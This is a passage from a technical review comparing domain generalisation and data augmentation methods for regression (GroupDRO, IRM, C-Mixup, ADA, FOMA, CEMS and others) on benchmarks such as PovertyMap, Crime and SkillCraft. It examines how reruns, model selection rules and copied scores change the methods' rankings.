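| Drug-target interaction, average R | 0.464 | 0.442 | 0.485 | 0.478 | 0.483 | 0.470 |
| Drug-target interaction, worst R | 0.429 | 0.407 | 0.435 | 0.432 | 0.432 | 0.443 |

All five methods beat ERM in the worst domain on Crime and SkillCraft, and all except GroupDRO beat it on drug-target interaction. None beats it on PovertyMap. Yao and colleagues conclude that such methods do not perform consistently across datasets.

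GroupDRO is the only one of the five that directly minimises the maximum loss across groups, but it doesn't have the best worst-domain score on any task. It ranks third of the six methods in the table on SkillCraft, fifth on PovertyMap and Crime, and last on drug-target interaction. It also has the worst average on every task except SkillCraft.

Methods often rank differently by average and worst-domain performance. On PovertyMap, V-REx has the highest average of the nine methods (0.83), but it scores lower than ERM in the worse of the urban and rural groups (0.48 against 0.50). Fish has the same average as ERM on PovertyMap but a far lower worst-group score. On SkillCraft, all five methods do worse than ERM on average but better in the worst rank. On drug-target interaction, Fish is sixth of the nine methods by average R and second by worst-year R.

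Five wins out of five on a task are weaker evidence than they seem, because all five comparisons use the same ERM result. If ERM's three runs happened to give high errors, every other method looks good by comparison. This matters most on SkillCraft, where the ERM figure for the worst rank is doubtful. Only V-REx and IRM would still beat ERM if its error were the 7.9 that Schneider and colleagues got in their rerun.

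Some of the differences are also small compared with the variation between seeds. GroupDRO's lead over ERM in the worst state on Crime is 0.005, and both methods have a standard deviation of 0.009. On drug-target interaction, GroupDRO trails ERM by 0.022 in the worst year, with a standard deviation of 0.039. Fish has a clearer lead on Crime, where its worst-state error is 0.152 (standard deviation 0.001) against 0.173 (0.009) for ERM.

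### The PovertyMap scores

Yao and colleagues took their PovertyMap scores for GroupDRO, IRM and CORAL from WILDS, but their ERM scores of 0.80 on average and 0.50 in the worse group are higher than the 0.78 and 0.45 that Koh and colleagues report in WILDS. In the worse group, GroupDRO scores 0.11 below the ERM score from Yao and colleagues but 0.06 below the one from WILDS. CORAL and IRM score 0.01 and 0.02 below the WILDS ERM score. Yao and colleagues name a larger network, ResNet-50, which may explain some of the difference between the ERM scores.

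Koh and colleagues used countries as the training domains on PovertyMap but scored models by the lower of the urban and rural correlations. Their version of GroupDRO therefore reduced the error in the worst training country, which need not improve the result for urban or rural areas, whichever is worse. Similarly, for land use they trained with years as domains and scored models on the worst region of the world.

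Wu and colleagues instead used urban and rural areas as the training domains, the same groups used to compute the worst-group score. GroupDRO still did worse than ERM, with a worst-group R of 0.37 to 0.42 against 0.48 to 0.49, depending on how they chose the final model. The mismatch between training domains and scored groups is therefore probably not the main reason for GroupDRO's poor result. However, GroupDRO's results varied widely across the folds, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.16.

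### Choosing the final model

Training a method produces many candidate models, because researchers try several settings and can stop training at different points. Choosing one of these models is called model selection. The obvious rule picks the model with the lowest error on held-out data from the training domains. A second rule picks the model with the lowest error in its worst training domain. A third uses data from outside the training domains, either from separate validation domains or from the test domains themselves.

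Using the test domains to choose settings makes the reported scores too optimistic. Suppose a researcher tries 20 equally good settings whose measured R values vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of 20 normal draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so picking the setting with the best test score would raise the reported R by about 0.037 without improving the model.

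Separate validation domains avoid this problem, but they may not resemble the test domains. In Koh and colleagues' PovertyMap results, IRM, CORAL and ERM ranked in opposite orders in the validation and test countries. Their worst-group R was 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51 in the validation countries, and 0.43, 0.44 and 0.45 in the test countries. GroupDRO came last in both.

Koh and colleagues tried penalty weights of 0.1, 1 and 10 for CORAL and of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 for IRM, and on PovertyMap they selected the smallest weight for each based on validation results. The tuned models were therefore as close to ordinary training as the search allowed, and an even smaller penalty might have done better. For ERM on PovertyMap, the worst-group R was 0.46 whether they tuned on seen or unseen countries.

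Wu and colleagues compared all three rules. They tried 20 random settings for each method, following DomainBed, a standard procedure for testing domain generalisation methods. They also introduced MC-Pseudolabel, which aims for predictions that are right on average at every level in every domain:

$$\mathbb{E}_e\big[\,y \mid f(x)=v\,\big]=v\qquad\text{for every domain } e \text{ and prediction } v$$

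Among places with a predicted wealth of 0.3, for example, the average true wealth should be 0.3 in both urban and rural areas. Wu and colleagues prove that this condition is equivalent to the one behind IRM, but they use a different method to reach it, called MC-Pseudolabel. It starts from an ordinary trained model and groups the training points by their predictions. Within each group, it fits a linear regression of the true label on the estimated probability that the point belongs to each domain, given its input and label. The fitted values become new labels, called pseudolabels, and the model trains on these. The method repeats these steps until improvement stops. It has no penalty weight to tune, so less depends on model selection.

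The table shows the results on PovertyMap and ACSIncome, where the task is to predict personal income from US census data and the domains are occupations. The columns "Average" and "Worst" refer to the first two selection rules, and "Outside" refers to the third, which used the validation countries for PovertyMap and a sample of test data for ACSIncome. REx is the family of methods that includes V-REx, and CLOvE penalises poor calibration in each training domain.

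| Method | PovertyMap worst-group R: Average | Worst | Outside | ACSIncome RMSE: Average | Worst | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.487 | 0.487 | 0.452 |
| GroupDRO | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.481 | 0.449 | 0.433 |
| REx | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.466 | 0.464 | 0.458 |
| IRM | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.466 | 0.466 | 0.465 |
| CLOvE | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.455 | 0.454 | 0.450 |
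| MC-Pseudolabel | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.428 | 0.425 | 0.411 |

The selection rule can change the ranking as much as the choice between average and worst-domain error does. Of the eleven methods that Wu and colleagues tested on ACSIncome, GroupDRO ranks ninth when selection is based on average error on the training domains and second under either of the other two rules. ERM has a higher error than IRM under the first two rules and a lower error under the third.

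On PovertyMap, the third rule, which uses data from outside the training countries, raises IRM's score by 0.07 and CLOvE's by 0.05, but ERM's and MC-Pseudolabel's by only 0.01. CLOvE then ties for first place, although ERM is ahead of it under the other two rules. A paper that used only the third rule would make CLOvE look like an improvement on ERM.

MC-Pseudolabel is the best or joint best method in every column. Its lead is convincing on ACSIncome, where it is about 0.03 ahead of the next method under the first rule and the spread between runs is below 0.01. On PovertyMap it leads ERM by 0.02, but the standard deviations across folds are 0.06 to 0.08, so only a fold-by-fold comparison could show whether the lead is real. On both tasks it still falls well short of an ordinary model trained on data from the test distribution, which reaches an R of 0.71 on PovertyMap and an RMSE of 0.332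 on ACSIncome.

Wu and colleagues' result for *gradient matching*, the idea behind Fish, goes against the pattern in the earlier table. Their version had an R of 0.02 on PovertyMap when they selected by average error. A correlation this close to zero means that the model learned almost nothing, so the problem was probably with optimisation and not with unseen countries.

### Tabular regression and changes in the input-label relation

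Two studies from 2023 tested robust training on a wider range of tabular data. *Wild-Tab* (Kolesnikov, 2023) compared ERM with nine other methods on three regression tasks: predicting the power consumption of simulated cargo ships, the power consumption of a real ship, and air temperature. The shifted test data came from later periods than the training data, and from different wind speeds or climates. The table gives the mean absolute error on this data for ERM, four of the methods above, and EQRM, which minimises a high percentile of the domain errors instead of the maximum.

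| Method | Simulated ship, kW | Real ship, kW | Air temperature, °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 932 | 1,576 | 1.741 |
| GroupDRO | 934 | 1,784 | 1.734 |
| V-REx | 1,094 | 1,628 | 1.739 |
| IRM | 934 | 1,782 | 1.737 |
| CORAL | 916 | 1,679 | 1.741 |
| EQRM | 950 | 1,627 | 1.761 |

Kolesnikov concludes that no method beat ERM by a significant margin. GroupDRO has the lowest temperature error of the six methods, but it is only 0.007 °C below ERM's. On the real ship, the other five methods all have higher errors than ERM. These are average errors, so they don't rule out lower error in the worst climate or wind conditions.

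Validation domains can also be misleading, as in the ship data. On the real ship, ERM's error was 1,002 kW on ordinary validation data and 628 kW on shifted validation data, so the shift seemed to make the task easier. But on the test data, ERM's error rose from 996 kW without the shift to 1,576 kW with it. A variant of ERM that limits the information in the features had the lowest error on the shifted validation data but did worse than plain ERM on the shifted test data.

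Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for such results in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. They built a benchmark, WhyShift, from census and traffic data and compared 22 methods on it. Its tasks are classification, but the data resembles that of Crime. For each pair of a training and a test domain, they estimated how much of the lost accuracy came from a change in the inputs (covariate shift) and how much from a change in the relation between inputs and label (concept shift). Accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points in 169 pairs, and concept shift accounted for over half of the fall in 87% of these.

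Concept shift also makes model selection less reliable. Liu and colleagues plotted accuracy in the test domain against accuracy in the training domain, using 200 settings for each method. In a simulated covariate shift between younger and older people, training-domain accuracy explained 84% of the variation in test-domain accuracy. When they trained on California and tested on Puerto Rico, it explained only 19%, so accuracy in California is a poor guide to which model will do best in Puerto Rico. The ranking of the methods also changed from one shift to another.

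A missing variable can matter more than the training method. An income classifier trained in California was 81.7% accurate there and 71.4% accurate in Puerto Rico. When Liu and colleagues added a person's ability to speak English to the inputs, the gap shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1 without any robust training. None of the five objectives above can add a variable that is missing from the data. On Crime, including the number of visitors to a town might help in a similar way.

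### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons reach much the same conclusion about robust objectives, although they concern classification. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found no objective that significantly beat ERM in either of two test settings, and several did significantly worse in one of them. The best alternative, a refined form of ordinary training called ERM++, gained a non-significant 0.8 percentage points. Earlier work found that well-tuned ERM matches or beats prominent methods, and *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) describes this finding as pivotal for the field.

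Combining several models has a better record. *High-Rate Mixout* (Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) reports that ensembles of 18 models beat both ERM and conventional domain generalisation methods by a large margin in image classification. The ensembles averaged either the models' predictions or their weights. The paper's own method gets similar accuracy from a single training run by repeatedly swapping most of the weights back to their pre-trained values.

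For regression, there is a simple mathematical reason to expect a benefit from averaging predictions. Let f̄ be the average of K models f₁ to f_K. Its error in any domain d is:

$$\text{MSE}_d(\bar f)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\text{MSE}_d(f_k)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\mathbb{E}_d\big[(f_k(x)-\bar f(x))^2\big]$$

The subtracted term, which measures how much the models disagree, is never negative. The averaged model's MSE is therefore no higher than the average of its members' MSEs, even in a domain that none of them has seen. Its worst-domain MSE likewise can't exceed the average of the members' worst-domain MSEs. The gain is largest where the models disagree most. Averaging looks promising for SkillCraft because networks trained with different seeds have very different errors in the worst rank. But it can't correct a mistake that all the models share, such as relying on metal roofs to predict wealth.

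### Counting the domains above a threshold

The results above use either an average or a maximum, but there are measures in between. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, use the share of domains in which a model's error is above a chosen threshold τ:

$$\text{Er}_\tau(f)=P_d\big(\text{err}_d(f)>\tau\big)$$

Their example shows why average error isn't enough. A classifier with an average error of 0.25 might be perfect in three quarters of the domains and wrong about everything in the rest. With a failure threshold of 0.3, it fails in 25% of domains. A classifier with an error of 0.25 in every domain has the same average but fails in none.

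Under this measure, worst-case training also has a guarantee for unseen domains. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with enough training domains, minimising the highest training-domain error, as GroupDRO does, very probably produces a model whose error stays below τ in all but a small share of new domains. The proof assumes that the training domains are random draws from the same source as future domains, and that some model in the class under consideration has an error of at most τ − α in every domain, where α is a safety margin. It covers yes-or-no labels, and they state that the result extends to regression.

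The number of domains needed depends on how freely the models can do well in some domains and badly in others. Dwork and colleagues measure this by the size of the largest set of domains such that, for every way of splitting it in two, some model has an error below τ − α in every domain of one part and above τ in every domain of the other. If this set is large, good results in the training domains are weak evidence of good results in new ones. If all the domains are very similar, a few are enough. In general, the size of the set is at most on the order of d log(1/α), where d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of a model class's flexibility. For large neural networks, this bound is far above the 13 or 14 training countries in PovertyMap. The requirement that domains be drawn at random also fails for SkillCraft and drug-target interaction, whose test domains are the highest ranks and the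 latest years, respectively.

Evaluating a finished model takes fewer domains. If a model fails in a share γ of all domains, it passes in n randomly drawn test domains with probability (1 − γ)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the share of failures for a model that passed every test:

$$\gamma = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

The limit is 28% with nine test domains, as on Crime, and 63% with three. Lowering it to 5% requires 59 test domains. These figures assume that the error in each domain is known exactly, which is far from true for small states, but they show that a good score in a few domains is weak evidence about the rest.

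For a percentile, such as the WILDS score for Amazon reviews, the researcher fixes a share of domains and reports an error, whereas for a threshold τ the researcher fixes the error and reports a share of domains. A threshold suits an application with a known tolerance, such as an aid programme that can correct errors up to a certain size. If the tolerance is unknown, the choice of τ is arbitrary and can change which model ranks first.

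The share also doesn't reflect how large the failures are. Suppose one model has errors of 5, 5, 5 and 20 in four domains, and another has errors of 9, 9, 9 and 11. With a threshold of 10, each fails in one of the four domains, even though the first has the lower mean error (8.75 against 9.5) and the second has the lower worst-domain error. The published average and maximum for Crime aren't enough to calculate the share, which requires the error in each of the nine states.

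## How reruns and the choice of measure change the ranking of data augmentation methods

Data augmentation adds artificial examples to the training data and keeps the ordinary objective, whereas GroupDRO and the other robust objectives change what the model minimises. C-Mixup, ADA, FOMA and CEMS are augmentation methods for regression, and none of them needs domain labels.

C-Mixup has the lowest published errors of the four on Crime, both on average and in the worst state. Its errors were higher when researchers reran it for two later papers, so whether a newer method beats C-Mixup on Crime depends on which scores a paper uses.

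### How the four methods create examples

C-Mixup builds on mixup, which blends two training examples, i and j, into a new one:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)\,x_j \qquad\qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)\,y_j$$

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Mixup picks the two examples at random, which can produce wrong labels in regression. Suppose the task is to predict which way a chair faces. Blending a picture of a chair at 0° with one at 180° can give a label of 90°, but the blended picture doesn't show a chair at 90°.

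C-Mixup therefore prefers pairs with similar labels. Given example i, it chooses example j with this probability:

$$P(j \mid i) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{(y_i-y_j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The bandwidth σ controls how strongly the sampling favors examples with similar labels. If σ is 0.1, an example whose label differs by 0.1 is 61% as likely to be chosen as one with the same label, and an example whose label differs by 0.3 is 1% as likely. Yao and colleagues note that results are close to those of ordinary mixup when σ is very large and to those of ordinary training (ERM) when it is very small.

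ADA, the method of Schneider and colleagues, first sorts the training data into clusters of similar points. It then moves each point along the line through the centre of its cluster. With c_x and c_y for the average input and label in the cluster, their formula simplifies to:

$$\tilde{x} = c_x + \frac{x-c_x}{\sqrt{\gamma}} \qquad\qquad \tilde{y} = c_y + \frac{y-c_y}{\sqrt{\gamma}}$$

The number γ is random. A value of 4 moves the point halfway to the centre, and a value of ¼ doubles its distance from the centre. ADA can therefore create points outside the range of the existing ones, while C-Mixup only creates points between two existing ones.

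FOMA comes from *First-Order Manifold Data Augmentation for Regression Learning*. It puts the inputs and labels of a small batch of examples into one table and applies singular value decomposition, which splits the table into patterns and gives each a singular value that measures its strength. FOMA keeps the strongest patterns, multiplies the singular values of the weaker ones by a random number between 0 and 1, and rebuilds the table. This moves the examples towards a flat surface that runs through the data. Plain FOMA estimates how many patterns to keep from the number of independent directions in the data. A variant, FOMA-ρ, keeps enough patterns to make up a chosen share of the total strength.

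FOMA's settings for drug-target interaction (DTI) and FOMA-ρ's settings for Crime shrink the largest singular values instead of the smallest, so good scores with these settings are not evidence that moving examples towards the flat surface helps.

The same two researchers later developed CEMS for data that follows a curved surface. Kaufman and Azencot (2025), in *Curvature Enhanced Data Augmentation for Regression*, describe four steps. CEMS finds a group of neighbouring examples, fits a flat surface to them, and estimates how the data curves away from it. It then takes a small random step u along the flat surface and adds the estimated distance g(u) between the flat surface and the curved one:

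$$g(u) \approx u^\top \nabla g + \tfrac{1}{2}\,u^\top H u$$

The first term describes the slope and the second describes the curvature. Kaufman and Azencot illustrate the difference with points on a sine wave. The new points from FOMA lie off the wave where it bends most, while those from CEMS lie close to it.

### Why C-Mixup might help in unseen domains

Yao and colleagues expect C-Mixup to help because examples with similar labels often come from different domains. Suppose towns in Ohio and Texas have the same crime rate. Blending them keeps what they have in common and averages out what differs between the states. A model trained on such blends should rely less on features specific to one state.

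Their theorem covers an idealised version of this case. Each input has a part z, which affects the label, and a part a, which has no effect on the label but varies between domains. The training data consists of pairs of examples with nearly the same z and opposite values of a:

$$x = (z,\;a) \qquad\qquad x' \approx (z,\;-a)$$

The two examples have nearly the same label, so C-Mixup is likely to pair them. Blending them equally gives a point close to (z, 0), which removes the misleading part. Yao and colleagues prove that, given enough data, a linear model trained with C-Mixup very probably has a lower mean squared error than one trained with ordinary mixup or with a version that pairs similar inputs.

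The theorem assumes covariate shift, which is doubtful for Crime and unlikely for SkillCraft. It also doesn't compare C-Mixup with ERM, and it concerns overall error rather than worst-domain error.

Some of the theorem's other conditions also fail on these tasks. The number of training examples must be smaller than the square of the number of features that affect the label. SkillCraft has 17 inputs, so the limit is at most 289, but the training data has 1,878 players. The theorem also requires a bandwidth well below the smallest difference between the labels of examples from different pairs. The labels in Crime have two decimals, so the 1,390 training communities share at most 101 values, and the smallest difference is zero. C-Mixup may still work on these tasks, but the evidence has to come from experiments.

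### Published and rerun scores

Schneider and colleagues ran C-Mixup with three seeds, using Yao and colleagues' released code and the published settings. The FOMA paper describes its C-Mixup scores as reproduced in the researchers' own environment. Both papers state that the published results could not be fully reproduced.

| C-Mixup's score | Published | Rerun by Schneider and colleagues | Rerun in the FOMA paper |
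|---|---|---|---|
| Crime, average RMSE | 0.123 | 0.132 | 0.131 |
| Crime, worst RMSE | 0.146 | 0.165 | 0.166 |
| SkillCraft, average RMSE | 5.201 | 6.216 | Not run |
| SkillCraft, worst RMSE | 7.362 | 8.223 | Not run |
| DTI, average R | 0.498 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| DTI, worst R | 0.458 | 0.435 | 0.441 |
| PovertyMap, average R | 0.81 | 0.804 | 0.803 |
| PovertyMap, worst R | 0.53 | 0.539 | 0.516 |

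The rerun PovertyMap scores differ from the published ones by far less than the standard deviation across folds, which is about 0.07. On the other three tasks, every rerun score is worse than the published one.

The choice of seeds is an unlikely explanation. For the worst state on Crime, the standard deviation over three seeds is 0.002 in the published results and 0.0045 in the rerun by Schneider and colleagues. The difference between the two averages then has this standard error:

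$$\sqrt{\frac{0.002^2 + 0.0045^2}{3}} \approx 0.003$$

The actual difference is 0.019, more than six times as large. Standard deviations from three runs are rough, but the gap is also more than four standard errors for the average error on SkillCraft and for both DTI scores. Only the gap in worst-rank error on SkillCraft is less clear, at 2.5 standard errors. The limited number of test communities doesn't explain the gap on Crime either, because the two papers probably used the same ones.

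The two reruns also agree closely, which makes a mistake by one team less likely. For Crime, the FOMA paper also includes a rerun of ADA, and its scores (0.130 on average and 0.156 in the worst state) match those published by Schneider and colleagues. But the FOMA paper gives two different worst-state errors for its rerun of C-Mixup, 0.166 in the main table and 0.161 in the appendix.

A rerun matters most when it includes ERM, because it then shows whether the method still improves on ordinary training. The next table shows C-Mixup's lead over ERM within each paper, with negative numbers where ERM did better.

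| C-Mixup's lead over ERM | Published | Rerun by Schneider and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Crime, average RMSE | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| Crime, worst RMSE | 0.027 | 0.005 |
| SkillCraft, average RMSE | 0.69 | −0.07 |
| SkillCraft, worst RMSE | 2.82 | −0.32 |
| DTI, average R | 0.034 | −0.009 |
| DTI, worst R | 0.029 | −0.004 |

In the rerun, C-Mixup is ahead of ERM only on Crime. Its lead of 0.005 in the worst state is about as large as either method's standard deviation over seeds. On SkillCraft, the worst-rank lead changed mostly because ERM's error was much lower in the rerun, while C-Mixup's was only 0.9 higher.

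### What the bandwidths suggest

With the published settings, C-Mixup would choose its pairs almost as randomly as ordinary mixup on Crime and DTI, so it is unclear how much its preference for similar labels contributes on these tasks. Yao and colleagues used a bandwidth of 1 on Crime, where labels run from 0 to 1. With this bandwidth, a community with the most different label possible is still 61% as likely to be chosen as one with the same label. For a typical pair of communities, whose labels differ by about 0.33, the figure is 95%. The bandwidth for DTI is 21. If the binding labels are on the usual logarithmic scale, even a difference of ten units, or a factor of ten billion in concentration, lowers the probability by only about 11%.

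SkillCraft is the opposite case, with a bandwidth of 0.0005. If the labels are in game units, two players whose reaction times differ by just 0.01 units (about a tenth of a millisecond) have practically no chance of being paired, so C-Mixup would nearly always pair a player with someone who has the identical label. The formula allows pairing a player with themselves, which just reproduces the original example. The result would be close to ordinary training, which fits the rerun, where C-Mixup and ERM have similar errors on SkillCraft.

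These calculations would change if the code rescales the labels before applying the formula. But the Crime results also suggest that the label rule matters little on that task, where Yao and colleagues applied both mixup and C-Mixup to the network's hidden layers, a technique called manifold mixup. Without the label rule, manifold mixup had an average error of 0.128 and a worst-state error of 0.154 in their results, and 0.128 and 0.155 in Schneider and colleagues' rerun. Adding the rule lowered both errors in the published results but raised both in the rerun. If the rule hardly affects which pairs are chosen, it probably caused neither change.

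### How copied scores change the ranking

The next table combines the results for all four methods. Each cell shows the average score, then the worst-domain score. The ERM and manifold mixup scores are from the reruns by Schneider and colleagues, except the ERM score for PovertyMap, which is from Yao and colleagues.

| Method | PovertyMap, R | DTI, R | Crime, RMSE | SkillCraft, RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
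| ERM | 0.80 / 0.50 | 0.483 / 0.439 | 0.136 / 0.170 | 6.147 / 7.906 |
| Manifold mixup | – | 0.474 / 0.431 | 0.128 / 0.155 | 5.908 / 9.264 |
| C-Mixup, published | 0.81 / 0.53 | 0.498 / 0.458 | 0.123 / 0.146 | 5.201 / 7.362 |
| C-Mixup, rerun by Schneider and colleagues | 0.804 / 0.539 | 0.474 / 0.435 | 0.132 / 0.165 | 6.216 / 8.223 |
| ADA | 0.794 / 0.522 | 0.493 / 0.448 | 0.130 / 0.156 | 5.301 / 6.877 |
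| FOMA | 0.776 / 0.492 | 0.496 / 0.430 | 0.132 / 0.164 | – |
| FOMA-ρ | 0.832 / 0.482 | 0.503 / 0.459 | 0.128 / 0.158 | – |
| CEMS | 0.81 / 0.50 | 0.511 / 0.465 | 0.128 / 0.159 | 5.142 / 6.322 |

To compare CEMS with other methods, Kaufman and Azencot took the other methods' scores from earlier papers. For C-Mixup they used the published scores, although their FOMA paper compares FOMA with the rerun. As a result, C-Mixup beats CEMS on both measures on Crime in their table, but CEMS wins on both if the scores from either rerun are used instead.

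The change affects the rest of the ranking less. In the worst state, CEMS ranks fifth of the seven methods in Kaufman and Azencot's table. With the rerun score for C-Mixup, it ranks fourth, behind manifold mixup, ADA and FOMA-ρ. CEMS and these three methods score within 0.004 of each other, which is small compared with the sampling error of a worst-state score on Crime.

A copied score is comparable with a new paper's own results only if the original setup would give the same score in the new paper's environment. Two reruns suggest that this isn't so for C-Mixup on Crime and DTI. There are still good reasons to copy published scores. A method's inventors have the most reason to tune it well, and using their best figures protects a newer paper from the suspicion that it ran competing methods badly.

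Copying scores from several papers also mixes experimental setups within one table. Kaufman and Azencot combine C-Mixup's published scores with ERM scores from Schneider and colleagues. As a result, C-Mixup appears to beat ERM by 0.54 on SkillCraft's worst-domain error. Neither original paper reports this gap, as C-Mixup is 2.82 ahead in one and 0.32 behind in the other.

Rerunning the competitors creates its own problem of unequal tuning. Schneider and colleagues tuned ADA with a search over many settings but ran C-Mixup and ERM with the settings published by Yao and colleagues. On SkillCraft, those settings include a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.01. ADA and CEMS, which have much lower errors on this task, both use 0.001. Their lead over ERM could therefore come partly from smaller training steps rather than the artificial examples. An ERM run with a learning rate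 of 0.001 would show how much, but neither paper includes one.

Training length also differs on DTI. The published settings for ERM and C-Mixup allow at most 20 passes through the training data, while CEMS uses 60 and FOMA-ρ uses 250. A method that trains for longer may score better for that reason alone, although longer training can also make a network fit its training data too closely.

The FOMA paper checks whether an elaborate method is needed by also reporting results for a model trained with random noise added to the inputs and labels, with the amount of noise chosen on the validation data. On DTI, this model had an R of 0.492 on average and 0.442 in the worst year. Plain FOMA had a slightly higher average (0.496) but a lower worst-year score (0.430 in the main table, although the appendix gives 0.442). FOMA-ρ scored higher than the noise-trained model on both measures.

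### Where average and worst-domain scores disagree

On PovertyMap, FOMA-ρ has the highest average R in the table, 0.832, but the lowest score in the worse of the urban and rural groups, 0.482, which is the official WILDS measure. Compared with ordinary training (ERM), its average is 0.03 higher and its worst-group score is 0.02 lower.

Both differences are smaller than the spread across folds. The standard deviations for the average and the worse group are 0.04 and 0.06 for FOMA-ρ, and 0.04 and 0.07 for ERM. The papers don't publish scores for each fold, so the methods can't be compared fold by fold.

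In the SkillCraft results of Schneider and colleagues, manifold mixup has the second-lowest average error of six methods but the fourth-lowest worst-rank error. ERM has an average error 0.24 higher than manifold mixup's but a worst-rank error 1.36 lower.

The two measures can also rank versions of a single method differently. The usual version of CEMS fits one flat surface to a whole batch of neighbouring examples. Kaufman and Azencot also tested a slower version that fits a separate surface for each example, which should follow the data more closely. On SkillCraft, the slower version has a lower average error (5.026 against 5.142) but a higher worst-rank error (8.063 against 6.322). They describe the two versions as having similar errors, which is fair for the other three datasets in the comparison, but in the worst SkillCraft rank the slower version also has a higher error than the ERM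 rerun (7.906).

Changing a method's settings has a similar effect. The next table shows the errors of CEMS on SkillCraft when Kaufman and Azencot changed the size of its random steps or the batch size.

| Setting of CEMS | Average RMSE | Worst-rank RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 5.142 | 6.322 |
| Steps one tenth of the size | 5.640 | 8.730 |
| Steps twice the size | 5.173 | 6.244 |
| Steps ten times the size | 5.971 | 7.370 |
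| Batch a quarter of the size | 5.148 | 6.667 |
| Batch four times the size | 5.871 | 8.420 |

The average error varies by 0.8 across these settings and the worst-rank error by 2.5. All six average errors are lower than ERM's 6.147, but two of the worst-rank errors are higher than its 7.906. Kaufman and Azencot conclude that CEMS isn't very sensitive to these settings. For the worst-rank error, that holds only fairly close to the defaults, so with poorly chosen settings CEMS could do worse than ERM instead of clearly better.

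### Counting the best results

Kaufman and Azencot state that CEMS achieves the best results in 6 of 9 tests. The nine tests are the average and worst-domain scores on Crime, SkillCraft, DTI and PovertyMap, plus the average on the artificial task of rotated clothing pictures. CEMS alone has the best score in all four tests on SkillCraft and DTI. It ties for best with C-Mixup on the clothing pictures, and with both mixup and C-Mixup on the PovertyMap average.

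The count also depends on which version of FOMA and which C-Mixup scores the table includes. Kaufman and Azencot use FOMA-ρ for Crime, DTI and the clothing pictures, but for PovertyMap they use plain FOMA (average 0.776) instead of FOMA-ρ (0.832). The table below gives the count for each combination, using the rerun scores from Schneider and colleagues.

| C-Mixup scores | FOMA version on PovertyMap | Sole best | Joint best | Total |
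|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Plain FOMA | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Published | FOMA-ρ | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Rerun | Plain FOMA | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Rerun | FOMA-ρ | 5 | 1 | 6 |

CEMS compares better with C-Mixup on the rerun scores because C-Mixup's errors are higher. C-Mixup's error on the clothing pictures rises from 0.146 to 0.158, and its average error on Crime rises above 0.128, the average error of CEMS, FOMA-ρ and manifold mixup.

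The nine columns are also not independent tests, because a task's average and worst-domain scores come from the same trained models and test data. A method that does well by chance in one column often does well in the other. Suppose seven methods are equally good and chance decides which comes first. If the two columns of a task were independent, a given method would lead in all four columns of two tasks about once in 2,400 times. If the same method always led in both columns of a task, this would happen once in 49 times. The actual probability is somewhere in between, so four wins on two tasks are much weaker evidence than four wins on four tasks.

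A count also doesn't show the size of each lead. The next table compares CEMS with the runner-up in the four columns where CEMS is the sole leader. The standard errors come from the published standard deviations over three seeds, so they don't include the uncertainty from the choice of test data.

| Measure | CEMS | Runner-up | Lead | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillCraft, average RMSE | 5.142 | 5.201 (C-Mixup, published) | 0.059 | 0.09 |
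| SkillCraft, worst RMSE | 6.322 | 6.877 (ADA) | 0.555 | 0.74 |
| DTI, average R | 0.511 | 0.503 (FOMA-ρ) | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| DTI, worst R | 0.465 | 0.459 (FOMA-ρ) | 0.006 | 0.006 |

None of the leads reaches two standard errors. Kaufman and Azencot highlight an 8% improvement on the worst SkillCraft rank. This is the lead over ADA, and ADA's standard deviation over seeds, 1.267, is more than twice as large. The gains over ERM are much clearer. On SkillCraft, CEMS has a worst-rank error 1.58 lower than the ERM rerun, with a standard error of about 0.2, although the different learning rates may explain part of the difference.

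With the scores that Kaufman and Azencot used, CEMS is best or joint best on four of five tasks by average score but on only two of four by worst-domain score, a difference that the combined total does not show. On PovertyMap, its worse-group score is the same as that of ordinary training.
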